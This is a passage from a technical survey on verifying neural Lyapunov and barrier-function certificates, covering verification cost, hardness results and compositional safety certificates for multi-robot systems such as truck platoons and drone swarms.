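Suppose a verifier covers the region $[-1, 1]^d$ with boxes of side 0.1. Each dimension has 20 intervals, so there are $20^d$ boxes, which is 400 in two dimensions, 64 million in six and about $10^{13}$ in ten. If the verifier checks a billion boxes per second, it needs under three hours in ten dimensions and about a thousand years in fifteen.

Branch-and-bound avoids most of these boxes when the inequality holds by a wide margin, but not in the worst case. Wei and colleagues proved upper bounds on the number of boxes their verifier needs to reach a precision $\delta$. If the verifier uses only a limit on how fast the function changes, the bound grows like $(1/\delta)^d$. If it also uses a limit on the second derivatives, the exponent falls to $d/2$. For $\delta = 0.01$ and $d = 6$, the bounds are $10^{12}$ and $10^6$ boxes, ignoring constants.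 Using second derivatives thus roughly doubles the dimension the verifier can handle with a given number of boxes, but the bound still grows exponentially with dimension.

Their verification times rise similarly with the number of variables. With two-layer networks and a graphics processor, checking the decrease condition took 0.7 seconds for the pendulum (two variables), 13 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart (four), about 8 minutes for a planar quadrotor (six) and 9.5 hours for a robot arm (eight). Because the systems also differ in other ways, these figures do not show exactly how time grows with the number of variables. On the arm, dReal had not finished after 12 hours.

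A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete for both the positivity and decrease conditions. Because the check is in co-NP, a false certificate has a short refutation, which is a single state where the condition fails. Completeness means that the check is as hard as any problem in co-NP, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

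The hardness proof for the decrease condition starts from a theorem of Murty and Kabadi (1987): it is NP-complete to decide whether a quadratic function is nonnegative somewhere in a polytope. Each term of the quadratic becomes one component of the dynamics $f$, and the network $V$ is built so that its gradient on that polytope is $(1, \dots, 1)$. The derivative $\nabla V \cdot f$ is then the sum of the components, which is the original quadratic, so a fast way to check the certificate would also be a fast way to answer the quadratic question. This is a worst-case result and does not predict how long it takes to check a typical network. It is also weaker than undecidability, which rules out any algorithm for some broader questions.

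Ten robots with four state variables each have a joint state of forty dimensions, far more than any of the general-purpose verifiers above can handle. Researchers can exploit the system's structure, for instance by giving each agent its own smaller certificate, or accept something less than a proof.

### A statistical estimate in place of a proof

Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, estimate the largest value of $\dot V$ on the region instead of bounding it. If the maximum is negative, $V$ decreases everywhere there. The method has the following steps:

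1. Start many random walks in the region. Each climbs toward larger values of $\dot V$, with noise added so that it does not settle on the first peak.
2. Divide the walks into blocks and keep only the largest final value in each block.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution, the family that describes the maxima of large samples, to these block maxima.
4. Read off the fitted distribution's upper endpoint, which estimates the true maximum of $\dot V$.
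5. Repeat the fit on resampled data to get an upper confidence bound for the endpoint, and accept $V$ if that bound is negative and the fit passes a statistical test.

Every step of SCORE uses only gradients at individual states, so the computation stays manageable as the dimension grows. In the main test, the system was $\dot x = Mx$, with $M$ a dense stable matrix, and each method had ten minutes. Combinations of neural networks and SMT solvers reached 2 to 10 dimensions. Sum-of-squares programming, which proves a polynomial nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares, reached 20 dimensions. SCORE accepted a certificate in 500 dimensions at a nominal confidence of 99.99%.

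This is an impressive test of speed, but the system is linear. Solving one matrix equation gives an exact quadratic certificate for a linear system, and a computer can do that for a 500 by 500 matrix in seconds. The test shows that the procedure runs in 500 dimensions, but not that its answer would be right for a nonlinear system of that size, where nobody could check it. The only nonlinear comparison is in two dimensions. For the Van der Pol oscillator run backward in time, sum-of-squares programming certified 95% of the true region of attraction. SCORE accepted 83% when given the same Lyapunov function and 37% with its own simpler function.

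The confidence level also depends on Zanotta and colleagues' assumption that the random walks have run long enough to reach their long-term distribution. In general they cannot verify this from finite runs, so they call the result a "conditional statistical certificate". If every walk misses a narrow peak where $\dot V$ is positive, the block maxima still look regular, but the 99.99% confidence level is unjustified. Blind sampling can miss such peaks too, though a walk that climbs is far better at finding them. The theory also assumes that the highest point is an isolated peak, without flat ridges.

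The maximum is harder to estimate reliably in high dimension. According to their theorem, the shape parameter of the fitted distribution is $\xi = -p/N$, where $N$ is the dimension and $p = 2$ for an ordinary rounded peak. The estimated maximum is the distribution's endpoint, $\mu - \sigma/\xi$, where $\mu$ is the location and $\sigma$ the scale. At $N = 500$, $\xi = -0.004$ and the endpoint lies 250 scale units above $\mu$. If the fit returned $-0.008$ instead, the distance would be 125. Small errors in $\xi$ therefore change the estimated maximum greatly, and an underestimate can make a bad function look safe.

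### What a correct proof still assumes

The theorems behind all these verifiers are about real numbers, but computers round, so a bound computed as $-10^{-12}$ may actually be positive. Hyperlyve's proof of completeness assumes it finds every polytope, but the program skips any whose largest inscribed ball is smaller than a tolerance. Wei and colleagues' algorithm reports success once its upper and lower bounds on the minimum differ by less than $\delta$, even if the lower bound is slightly below zero. These gaps are tiny and rarely matter for a function with a wide margin. Where they do matter, Liu suggests using exact fractions and arithmetic that always rounds in the safe direction for part of the check. A Lean proof involves no rounding. The controller on the robot still rounds, so it computes a slightly different function from the one in the theorem.

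A more systematic gap occurs near the equilibrium. Since $\dot V = 0$ at the equilibrium, no upper bound on $\dot V$ over a box that contains it can be negative. Most tools therefore leave out a small hole around it, with a radius of about $10^{-6}$ for Hyperlyve, $10^{-4}$ for Fossil and $10^{-2}$ for LyZNet. The tools can then prove only that trajectories reach a small set around the hole and stay in it, provided that this set is a sublevel set of $V$ inside the certified region. Inside the hole, the system could circle forever or settle slightly away from the equilibrium. A circle of radius $10^{-6}$ is harmless for most engineering purposes, but the proof no longer establishes asymptotic stability.

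A separate argument can cover the neighbourhood of the equilibrium that the computer could not. In the opening system, simple algebra is enough, because $x^2 + y^2$ has derivative $-2x^2(1-y) - 2y^2$, which is negative whenever $y < 1$ except at the origin. Liu builds the same idea into the network. The function has the form $V_p(x)\,e^{G(x)}$, where $V_p$ is a simple function already proved to work near the equilibrium and $G$ is a trained correction with $G(0) = 0$. Close to the equilibrium $V_p$ dominates, so the product decreases there regardless of how $G$ was trained. Explicit bounds on the derivatives of $G$ determine how far from the equilibrium this argument holds, and an ordinary verifier checks the rest of the region.

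The largest assumption is the model. A certificate is a theorem about the function $f$ that someone wrote down or learned from data, and the machine may obey a different one. If the true dynamics differ from $f$ by at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\dot V \le \nabla V\cdot f + \epsilon\,\|\nabla V\|,$$

and Wei and colleagues verify this stronger inequality. Take $f = -x$ and $V = \tfrac12x^2$ with an error of up to 0.1. The right side is $-x^2 + 0.1|x|$, which is negative only for $|x| > 0.1$, so the guarantee weakens from convergence to zero to convergence to within 0.1 of it. Someone must still supply the number $\epsilon$, and Wei and colleagues treat that as a separate problem. If it comes from a statistical fit that holds with 95% confidence, so does the stability guarantee.

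With several agents, $f$ includes every agent's policy, so modelling error includes any difference between another agent's actual and modelled behaviour. One can measure this difference in advance for a fixed policy, but it can grow after the proof is finished if the agent keeps learning. Only checks during operation would reveal the growth.

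## Certificates for many agents with fixed policies

Ten robots may have forty state variables between them, but each robot reacts mainly to the few others near it, and the robots often have the same dynamics. Two kinds of certificate, both for fixed policies, use these facts. One gives each agent its own Lyapunov function and bounds how strongly its neighbours can disturb it. The other applies a single barrier function to each agent's neighbourhood in turn.

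Splitting a certificate by agent greatly reduces the number of neurons needed to represent it, even before verification. Grüne (2020), in *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks*, studied how many neurons a network needs to approximate a Lyapunov function to within $\varepsilon$. For a general function of $n$ variables with bounded derivatives up to order $m$, the number grows like $\varepsilon^{-n/m}$, and no better rate is possible. If the function is a sum $V(x) = \sum_i V_i(x_i)$, where each $x_i$ is the state of one small subsystem, the number grows only polynomially with $n$.

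For ten robots with four variables each, $m = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a general network needs $10^{20}$ neurons, ignoring constants. For the sum, approximating each of the ten terms to within 0.01 is enough, which takes $10^4$ neurons per term and $10^5$ in all.

If the subsystems don't interact, each term decreases on its own, so the sum is a Lyapunov function. If they interact, one agent can increase another's term, and a proof needs a bound on that effect.

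### Bounding the push from neighbours

A subsystem is input-to-state stable if two things together bound its distance from equilibrium: a part that depends on where it started and fades to zero, and a part that depends only on the largest input so far. Without input it converges, and with a small input it stays close. For an agent in a group, the inputs are its neighbours' states. Grüne uses the matching condition on a Lyapunov function,

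$$\nabla V_i \cdot f_i \;\le\; -\alpha_i(\|x_i\|) + \sum_{j \ne i} \gamma_{ij}\big(V_j(x_j)\big),$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_{ij}$ are increasing functions that are zero at zero. The function $\gamma_{ij}$, called a gain, measures how hard agent $j$ can push $V_i$ up. A small-gain condition requires the gains to be weak enough, compared with the decay $\alpha_i$, that a disturbance dies out as it passes around the group. Rescaled versions of the $V_i$ then add up to a Lyapunov function for the whole system.

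Computer scientists call this pattern assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component's output is guaranteed to meet a condition if its inputs meet theirs. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) works out the general algebra and leaves practical tools to later work.

NeurISS, the method of *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, trains neural networks to meet a version of the condition that involves only an agent and its neighbours. Agent $i$ has a policy $u_i = \pi_i(x_i)$ and a function $V_i(x_i)$ that is zero on a goal set and grows with distance from it. The central lemma requires that, in every state,

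$$V_i(x_i) \ge \max_{j \in \mathcal N_i} \chi_{ij}\big(V_j(x_j)\big) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla V_i \cdot f_i \le -\alpha_i V_i.$$

Here $\mathcal N_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours, $\alpha_i$ is now a positive number, and each gain satisfies $\chi_{ij}(s) < s$ for $s > 0$. So $V_i$ must decrease unless some neighbour's value is clearly larger. If every agent meets this condition, the whole system converges to the goal set from any starting state.

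This holds because the agent with the largest value at any moment has a $V_i$ at least as large as each neighbour's $V_j$, and therefore larger than $\chi_{ij}(V_j)$. Its value must then be falling at rate $\alpha_i$ or faster. The maximum over the group therefore falls exponentially, even though the value of an agent far below its neighbours may rise for a while. The argument does not depend on the number of agents.

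### From five trucks to a hundred

The standard example is a platoon of trucks. The lead truck drives independently, the tail truck keeps the platoon's total length roughly constant, and the $n$ trucks between them try to space themselves evenly. Each middle truck observes only its own speed and the gaps to the trucks directly ahead and behind.

Suppose that for $n = 5$ we have policies and functions that satisfy the lemma, and that trucks 2, 3 and 4 share one policy and one function. In a longer platoon, the first truck uses truck 1's policy and function, the last uses truck 5's, and all the others use the shared pair. The condition for truck 50 involves its own state, its two neighbours' states and the three functions they use. Truck 3 already met the same condition in the short platoon. Every other truck in the long platoon also has a counterpart in the short one, so the lemma applies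 to any $n$ without new training.

The correspondence must cover the neighbours' functions as well as their dynamics. The second truck of the long platoon must correspond to truck 2, because the truck ahead of each uses $V_1$. The published example matches it with truck 3, where the truck ahead uses $V_2$. This leaves a small gap in the argument, which matching it with truck 2 closes.

An implication has no gradient, so the training loss adds two penalties, one when $V_i$ exceeds the threshold and one when $V_i$ fails to decrease. The implication holds if either penalty is zero, but training tries to reduce both. The gain is $\chi(s) = cs$, and the architecture keeps the trained coefficient $c$ between 0 and 1.

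In simulations of small networks, NeurISS usually beat reinforcement learning and classical controllers. It had the highest reward on voltage control (8 state variables), five trucks (15) and four drones (24). On five connected microgrids (10), a reinforcement learner that also used a Lyapunov function scored higher, with 2,235 against NeurISS's 2,027.

The same policies then ran on 100 trucks and on a 10 by 10 formation of drones. NeurISS had the smallest tracking error of the three methods that need only local information, up to 75% lower than that of reinforcement learning. Training a centralized controller for the 100 drones would have taken about 250 hours.

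These experiments tested the controllers but not the certificates. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* lists as a limitation that nobody verified the trained functions, so they remain candidate certificates. The transfer argument is also doubtful for the drones, because each drone in a 2 by 2 formation has two neighbors, while a drone inside the 10 by 10 formation has four.

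### What the local check costs

The two-learner example extends to $n$ agents with equal positive coupling. Let $x_i$ now be the state of agent $i$ under a fixed policy, with

$$\dot x_i = -a x_i - b \sum_{j \ne i} x_j, \qquad a, b > 0.$$

If all the $x_i$ are equal, they decay at rate $a + (n-1)b$. If they add up to zero, the others sum to $-x_i$, so each follows $\dot x_i = -(a-b)x_i$. Every state is a combination of these two cases, so the system is stable exactly when $b < a$, however many agents there are.

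Now check it agent by agent, with $V_i = |x_i|$. (Squares lead to the same answer.) Each agent has

$$\dot V_i \le -aV_i + b\sum_{j \ne i} V_j,$$

and for the agent with the largest value the right side is at most $-(a - b(n-1))V_i$. The small-gain argument therefore works when $b(n-1) < a$. With $a = 1$ and ten agents, it certifies couplings up to 0.111, while the system is in fact stable up to 1. With a hundred agents the certified limit is about 0.01 and the true limit is still 1.

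The loss comes from the absolute values, which discard the sign of the coupling. If we replace $b$ by $-b$, every local inequality above stays the same, but when $b(n-1) > a$, equal states now grow at rate $b(n-1) - a$. By Peng and Liu's limit, no sound method that uses only the size of the coupling can then certify the original system. With two agents the small-gain condition is $b < a$, which is exact, so the earlier example showed no loss.

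Giving each agent its own function is not what causes the loss. The sum $V = \tfrac12\sum_i x_i^2$ consists of single-agent functions, and

$$\dot V = -(a-b)\sum_i x_i^2 - b\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2,$$

which is negative away from the origin whenever $b < a$. But the last term involves every agent's state at once, so no agent can check this inequality with its neighbours' bounds alone. For a linear system, the joint check is easy. For ten neural policies, it is the forty-dimensional problem again.

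The local condition is much less conservative for sparse networks. If the agents stand in a line and each is affected only by the agents next to it, the condition is $2b < a$. For ten agents with $a = 1$, the exact limit on $b$ is 0.521 and the certified limit is 0.5, and the difference shrinks as the line grows. A platoon is therefore close to the best case for this method, and a group in which every agent affects every other is the worst.

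The line also shows why a transfer has to match the neighbours' functions. Let $a = 1$ and $b = 0.6$. Lines of three or four agents are stable, but lines of five or more are unstable, even though each of their agents has the same dynamics and number of neighbours as some agent in the line of three. The line of three has a certificate, but it has to scale the middle agent's function differently from the other two. In a longer line, an interior agent can have interior neighbours, so its neighbours' functions no longer match those in the line of three.

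### One barrier function for every neighbourhood

For collision avoidance, engineers usually write one barrier function for each pair of agents. An agent in a crowd must then satisfy many inequalities at once, and if its acceleration is limited, there may be no action that satisfies them all. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a graph control barrier function, which takes an agent's whole neighbourhood as input.

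Each agent senses others within a radius $R$. Let $\bar x_i$ be the list of states of agent $i$ and its nearest neighbours. The list has a fixed length $M$, the largest number of agents, including agent $i$ itself, that a neighbourhood can hold without a collision. Empty places in the list get a constant. A smooth function $h$ of such a list is a graph control barrier function if the agents have policies for which

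$$\dot h(\bar x_i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal N_i} \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}\,\dot x_j \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(\bar x_i)\big)$$

holds for every agent, in every joint state and for every number of agents $N \ge M$. Here $\mathcal N_i$ includes agent $i$, and the neighbours move according to their own policies. In addition, $h$ must ignore agents at the edge of the sensing range: dropping an agent at distance $R$ leaves $h$ unchanged, and the gradient with respect to that agent's state is zero.

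This last requirement is needed because the list of neighbours changes as agents move. If $h$ jumped when a new agent came into range, it could drop from positive to negative without violating the inequality. As long as no agents collide, an agent can enter or leave the list only at distance $R$, where it has no effect on $h$, so the value of $h$ along a trajectory stays smooth.

Let $\mathcal C_N$ be the set of joint states of $N$ agents in which $h(\bar x_i) \ge 0$ for every agent $i$. The theorem assumes that, for every $N$, $\mathcal C_N$ contains no collisions. Then a group that starts in $\mathcal C_N$ never leaves it, so no agent ever collides. The proof applies the usual barrier argument to each agent between successive changes of neighbours.

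Because $h$ takes a list of fixed length, the same function works for 8 agents or 1,000. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023) presented the original version of the method, with a theorem that applied only to one given number of agents.

The theorem requires the inequality to hold for every possible configuration of neighbours around an agent. In the planar experiments, the sensing radius is 0.5 and each agent has radius 0.05. The sensed agents must not overlap and all lie within a disc of radius 0.55, so there can be at most 121 of them, and about 90 do fit. With four state variables per agent, that makes over 350 variables, and the neighbours' actions also depend on *their* neighbours. The number of variables doesn't grow with $N$, which is a real gain, but it is far more than the general-purpose verifiers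 in the previous section can handle.

Zhang and colleagues therefore did not verify their trained network, a task they call "difficult, if not impossible". The network also meets the edge requirement only approximately. It multiplies each neighbour's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, and in the experiments these weights approached zero near distance $R$ without any special training. But the weights come from a softmax, whose outputs are always positive, so they never reach zero exactly.

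### Eight agents in training, 1,024 in testing

GCBF+ trains $h$ and the policy together, on simulations with 8 agents. The loss penalizes sampled states that violate the barrier inequality or give $h$ the wrong sign. It also pulls the policy toward a reference action. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, this is the one closest to heading straight for the goal. Computing it requires solving one optimization problem for all the agents together during training, but afterwards each agent acts on what it senses.

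A state can be unsafe before any collision occurs, as when a car is moving too fast to stop before it hits a wall. GCBF+ therefore labels a state as safe only if the current policy avoids collisions for the next $T$ steps, with $T = 32$ for all but the simplest dynamics. In a test with $T = 4$, the safety rate dropped.

Zhang and colleagues tested five kinds of agents. Three have linear dynamics: agents that set their velocity directly, agents that set their acceleration, and a simplified drone. The other two, a car that has to steer and a detailed model of a small quadrotor called the Crazyflie, have nonlinear dynamics. An agent counts as successful if it reaches its goal and never collides. In the main series of tests, the area stayed fixed while the number of agents rose from 8 to 1,024.

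Every method did worse on the nonlinear dynamics, but GCBF+ still led. Its success rate was higher than that of InforMARL, a multi-agent reinforcement learning method, by 44 percentage points on the car and 45 on the Crazyflie. It was higher than that of the 2023 version by 55 points on the car and 65 on the Crazyflie. The 2023 version succeeded less than 10% of the time in these settings, and GCBF+ more than 55%. The methods were closer on the linear dynamics, where GCBF+ improved the safety rate by about 5%.

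With more than 1,000 agents, GCBF+ kept over 80% of them free of collisions, which is a strong result for a policy trained on 8. If the learned function met the theorem's conditions and every run started in $\mathcal C_N$, the only collisions would be those caused by the simulation's discrete time steps. The experiments started from random positions, so some collisions may be due to starts outside $\mathcal C_N$ and others to a learned function that doesn't meet the conditions, and we can't tell from the success rates how many had each cause.

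Fewer agents reached their goals as the area filled up. The part of the controller that steers agents toward their goals is simple and cannot resolve a deadlock, in which agents block each other and all wait. Deadlock doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only safety. In the same crowds, InforMARL still brought nearly all its agents to their goals, but with many more collisions. Avoiding collisions slows agents even when there is no deadlock. In a test with 1,024 agents that control their acceleration, about 90% arrived within ten times the time they would have needed if they had ignored each other.

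Crowding matters more than the number of agents. In another series, with up to 128 obstacles, GCBF+ succeeded more than 98% of the time with both 256 and 1,024 agents. The planar area in that series grew with the group, which kept the density at one agent per unit of area, compared with 0.5 in training. In the main series, 1,024 of the same agents shared an 8 by 8 square, a density of 16 per unit. The policy therefore carried over almost without loss to a group 128 times as large as in training when the density was similar, and the losses came when the density was 32 times as high as in training.

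The controller also worked on real Crazyflie drones. Six drones swapped places 32 times without a collision. The largest flight had eight drones, the same number as in training.

### Certificates that a verifier has checked

Verified certificates for large groups have so far come from the per-agent approach, where each check involves one agent and a few neighbours. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves string stability, which means that a disturbance doesn't grow as it travels from agent to agent. Without it, light braking at the front of a platoon can become a stop-and-go wave farther back, even if every vehicle is stable by itself. The paper's formal definition bounds the worst deviation of any agent, and the bound must not depend on the number of agents.

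The certificate again has one function per agent. In discrete time, with $d_{i,k}$ for the outside disturbance on agent $i$ at step $k$, the condition is

$$V_i(x_{i,k+1}) \le \sum_{j \in \mathcal N_i \cup \{i\}} \gamma_{ij} V_j(x_{j,k}) + \psi\,|d_{i,k}|, \qquad \sum_{j} \gamma_{ij} \le 1 - \varepsilon,$$

for some $\psi \ge 0$ and $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Without disturbances, the largest $V_i$ in the group shrinks by the factor $1 - \varepsilon$ at every step. Disturbances can raise it by at most $\psi/\varepsilon$ times the largest one. With $\psi = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is a factor of ten, for five vehicles or five thousand.

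Training finds the numbers $\gamma_{ij}$ together with the functions, and rescales them so that the sums are always small enough. A neural network verifier then checks one agent at a time and returns counterexamples for further training. Zhou and colleagues also reuse the result of one check for all agents with the same dynamics and surroundings. Training and verifying every agent took about 30 minutes for 10 vehicles but exceeded the four-hour limit for 50. With reuse, 50 vehicles took about 18 minutes, 20 drones 20 minutes, and 50 microgrid nodes under 18 minutes.

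If new vehicles join at the back and those in front don't react to them, the old certificate stays valid and only the new vehicles need checking. For five vehicles added to an existing five, this cut verification time from 236 seconds to 61, although training took most of the total time either way.

In a simulated platoon, Zhou and colleagues varied the lead vehicle's speed in slow waves and measured the largest ratio of a vehicle's speed error to that of the vehicle ahead. A ratio above 1 means the wave is growing. With waves of 7 m/s, the original reinforcement learning policy reached 4.61, a controller trained with the NeurISS method reached 1.12, and the verified controller stayed at 0.993. At 4 m/s the NeurISS controller also stayed below 1, so testing only with milder waves would not have revealed its failure.

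The proof concerns a neural network model $\tilde f_i$ of each agent's dynamics, and a safety margin has to cover the difference from the true dynamics $f_i$. To find it, one measures the largest error $\hat\epsilon_i$ on a grid of states and adds an allowance for the points between. In the version without a controller, the margin is

$$\delta_i = L_{V_i}\Big(\hat\epsilon_i + \tfrac12\big(L_{f_i} + L_{\tilde f_i}\big)\,|\Delta|\Big),$$

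where each $L$ limits how fast a function can change and $|\Delta|$ is the diagonal of a grid cell. Suppose an agent and its neighbours have five variables between them, each ranging over one unit, and both models have $L = 1$. A grid with spacing 0.1 has about 160,000 points, and the allowance is 0.22 even if the two models agree at every one of them. Reducing it to 0.022 takes ten billion points. The cost no longer grows with the size of the group, but it still grows exponentially with the size of a neighbourhood.

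The formula also needs $L_{f_i}$, the limit for the true dynamics, which Zhou and colleagues assume can be derived from physics. Their platoon includes human drivers whose behaviour they treat as unknown, so for those vehicles the limit is an assumption about how people drive.

With the margin, the verifier has to prove that $V_i$ at the next step is at most the right side of the condition minus $\delta_i$. At the equilibrium without disturbances, this bound is $-\delta_i$, which $V_i$ cannot meet because it is never negative. The check therefore has to leave out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, as it did for single systems.

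### Reaching a goal while avoiding collisions

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, combine stability and safety. Each agent has a Lyapunov function $V_i$ for reaching its goal and a barrier function $h_i$ for avoiding collisions, and its neighbours may change as it moves. The conditions are

$$\dot V_i \le \sum_j \lambda_{ij} V_j, \qquad \dot h_i \ge \sum_j \mu_{ij} h_j,$$

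where the sums run over agent $i$ and its current neighbours, and $\lambda_{ij}$ and $\mu_{ij}$ are nonnegative for $j \ne i$. The matrix $\Lambda$ of all the $\lambda_{ij}$ must also have only eigenvalues with negative real part. Then there are positive weights $p_i$ for which $\sum_i p_i V_i$ decreases exponentially. Losing a neighbour removes a nonnegative term from the bound on $\dot V_i$, so the same weights keep working. For the $n$ agents with equal coupling, this test gives $b(n-1) < a$ once more.

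Inside the safe set every $h_j$ is nonnegative, so the neighbours' terms can only make the barrier condition stricter, by requiring $h_i$ to grow more or fall more slowly. They relax the condition only where some neighbour is already unsafe.

Training and verifying a platoon from scratch took 37 minutes for three vehicles and two hours for six, and it timed out for 30. Zhou and colleagues then reused the three-vehicle result on platoons of 30 and 300 without further training or verification. The verified controller's average time to collision (higher is safer) was 27.9, compared with 27.4 for the uncertified controller it started from and 24.0 for a controller with a separate certificate for each vehicle. Its tracking error was 12% higher than the uncertified controller's. Zhou and colleagues also simulated four wheeled robots moving in formation around three obstacles.

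The error margin is weaker than in the 2025 work. It covers the errors from treating continuous time as discrete steps and the largest model error on the grid, but the formula does not account for model error between grid points.

A more serious problem with the reuse is that both the 2025 and the 2026 theorem require a map from the agents of the new system to those of the verified one, with no two agents mapped to the same one. No such map exists from 300 vehicles to three, so the theorems as stated don't cover the large platoons. For string stability, we can fix this by matching each agent's neighbourhood separately, including the functions, as in the truck example. The sum of the $\gamma_{ij}$ depends only on one agent and its neighbours, so it carries over.

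The eigenvalues of $\Lambda$ depend on the whole group and don't carry over in the same way. In the line with $b = 0.6$, the matrix passes the test for three agents but fails it for five, and the five agents are in fact unstable. Either of two additional conditions would make the argument work. The first is that each vehicle reacts only to those ahead of it. $\Lambda$ is then triangular and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, so a platoon of any length passes if each vehicle does. The second is that every row of $\Lambda$ sums to less than some fixed negative number, which can also be checked locally.

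The table sets the group that each method trained or verified on beside the largest group it was used for.

| Method | Source | Property | Trained or verified on | Largest group | Proved or sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurISS | *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* | Convergence | 5 trucks, 4 drones | 100 trucks, 100 drones | Sampled |
| Graph barrier function, 2023 | Zhang and colleagues | No collisions | 16 agents | Over 1,000 agents | Sampled |
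| GCBF+ | Zhang and colleagues | No collisions | 8 agents | 1,024 agents | Sampled |
| String-stability certificate | Zhou and colleagues | Bounded effect of disturbances | One agent of each kind, with its neighbours | 50 vehicles, 20 drones, 50 microgrid nodes | Proved, given the error bounds and neighbourhood matching |
| Reach-while-avoid certificate | Zhou and colleagues | Convergence and no collisions | 3 vehicles | 300 vehicles | Proved for 3, given the error bounds; 300 needs a further condition on $\Lambda$ |

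## When the other agents change their policies

A verified certificate for a platoon of 50 vehicles holds only while all 50 keep the policies that the verifier checked. If one vehicle continues learning, its neighbours' certificates can become false even if the neighbours themselves haven't changed.

### The neighbours' actions inside the proof

The derivative in the graph barrier condition sums the effects of every agent in the neighbourhood, and each agent moves according to $\dot x_j = f(x_j) + g(x_j)\,u_j$, where $u_j$ is its action. Agent $i$ chooses only $u_i$, so the proof substitutes the neighbours' policies for the other actions. GCBF+ uses this dependence in training by also adjusting the neighbours' controllers when the condition is violated at agent $i$, so agents learn to help keep each other safe. But, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the condition holds in operation only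 if all the other agents follow the policy used in training.

Two robots on a line illustrate the problem. Let $h$ be the gap between them minus the smallest permitted gap, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the speeds at which they approach each other. Then $\dot h = -(a_1 + a_2)$, and with $\alpha(h) = h$ the barrier condition is

$$a_1 + a_2 \le h.$$

At $h = 0.4$, the robots may close the gap at a combined speed of 0.4. If they split this equally, each may approach at 0.2. If robot 1 then learns to approach at 1.0, the condition becomes $a_2 \le -0.6$, so robot 2 has to retreat at 0.6 or faster. If robot 2 keeps its old policy, $a_2 = h/2$, the gap reaches its minimum after 0.36 units of time. Even if robot 2 notices the change, it may be unable to retreat fast enough. If it can retreat at no more than 0.5 and robot 1 keeps approaching at 1.0, the gap shrinks from any starting distance, and no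 certificate exists for the pair.

Engineers who write barrier functions by hand often divide the safety condition explicitly between agents. In one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with GCBF+, each agent in a pair satisfies half of the inequality, so together they satisfy all of it. Nobody controls an obstacle, so the agent must satisfy the whole inequality itself, and it therefore has to know which of the things around it will cooperate. If it mistakes a cooperating agent for an obstacle, it moves too cautiously, while the opposite mistake can cause a crash. A neighbour that keeps learning may start or stop cooperating without notice.

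Two of their experiments show what happens when agents misjudge their neighbours. In the first, each agent planned ahead assuming that the others would keep their current velocity. The success rate fell sharply as the number of agents grew, and safety was worst for agents that can change velocity instantly, where the assumption is least accurate. In the second, a person carried an obstacle among real drones running GCBF+. The drones avoided it throughout, although they didn't know its path in advance and it moved as fast as they could. So the learned controller can handle at least one moving obstacle that doesn't run the same controller, though the theorem doesn't cover that case.

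### Assuming the worst about the neighbours

The most cautious remedy is to leave the neighbours' policies out of the proof and assume only a bound on what they can do. For stability, the Lyapunov condition that Wei and colleagues verify already has a term for model error, which can also cover the neighbours' actions. The bound on the error may depend on the state, so a distant neighbour can count for less.

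As with model error, the guarantee weakens from convergence to ultimate boundedness, which means that the state enters a ball around the target and stays there. If the condition holds at every distance of $\mu$ or more from the target, the ball's radius is usually larger than $\mu$. For example, if $V$ lies between $\|x\|^2$ and $4\|x\|^2$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the guaranteed radius is 0.2, provided the certified region contains that ball.

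A bound based on physical limits holds under any change of policy, because a motor's top speed doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. But the bound also covers behaviour that the neighbour may never show. In the two-robot example with a top speed of 1.0, each robot must keep $a_i \le h - 1$. At $h = 0.4$ it retreats at 0.6 even when the other is standing still. Two such robots settle at $h = 1$ and never come closer. A third robot between them would need the gaps on its two sides to add up to at least 2, because otherwise it can't satisfy both conditions.

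Wei and colleagues tested the method on six systems, all single machines. The tests therefore show that a verifier can handle the extra term, but not how much room a system of many agents would lose to it.

### Keeping a margin and limiting the updates

If neighbours change only a little, the proof needs much less room. Suppose that a verifier has proved more than the barrier condition requires, namely

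$$\dot h_i \ge -\alpha(h_i) + m$$

for the current policies and some margin $m > 0$. Each neighbour $j$ then changes its policy from $\pi_j$ to $\pi_j'$, and the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon_j$ in any state. Only the terms containing $u_j$ change, so the new derivative satisfies

$$\dot h_i \ge -\alpha(h_i) + m - \sum_j L_{ij}\,\varepsilon_j, \qquad L_{ij} = \max_x \Big\|\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}\,g(x_j)\Big\|.$$

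The original certificate remains valid as long as the sum is at most $m$.

For example, if $m = 0.02$, the margin that Zhang and colleagues use in training, and an agent has four neighbours with sensitivities $L_{ij} = 1$, each neighbour may change its action by up to 0.005. That is 0.25% of the range for actions between $-1$ and 1. If the agent itself is learning too, five agents share the margin and each gets 0.004. GCBF+ also imposes the margin only as a training penalty on sampled states, so someone would have to prove that it holds everywhere before the agents could use it.

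The allowance covers the total change since the last proof, so ten updates of 0.0005 in the same direction use it up. It also applies to changes in actions, while learning algorithms usually limit changes in the network's parameters. A small parameter change can change the action a lot in some states. To enforce the limit, the agents need either a proven bound on how strongly parameters affect actions or a filter that clips each new action to within $\varepsilon_j$ of the action chosen by the policy used in the last proof.

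If the verified region extends a little beyond the safe set, exceeding the allowance slightly can violate safety only slightly. With $\alpha(h) = h$ and an excess of $e$, the condition becomes $\dot h \ge -h - e$, so $h$ can't fall below $-e$. An excess of 0.01 lets the robots come at most 0.01 closer than permitted.

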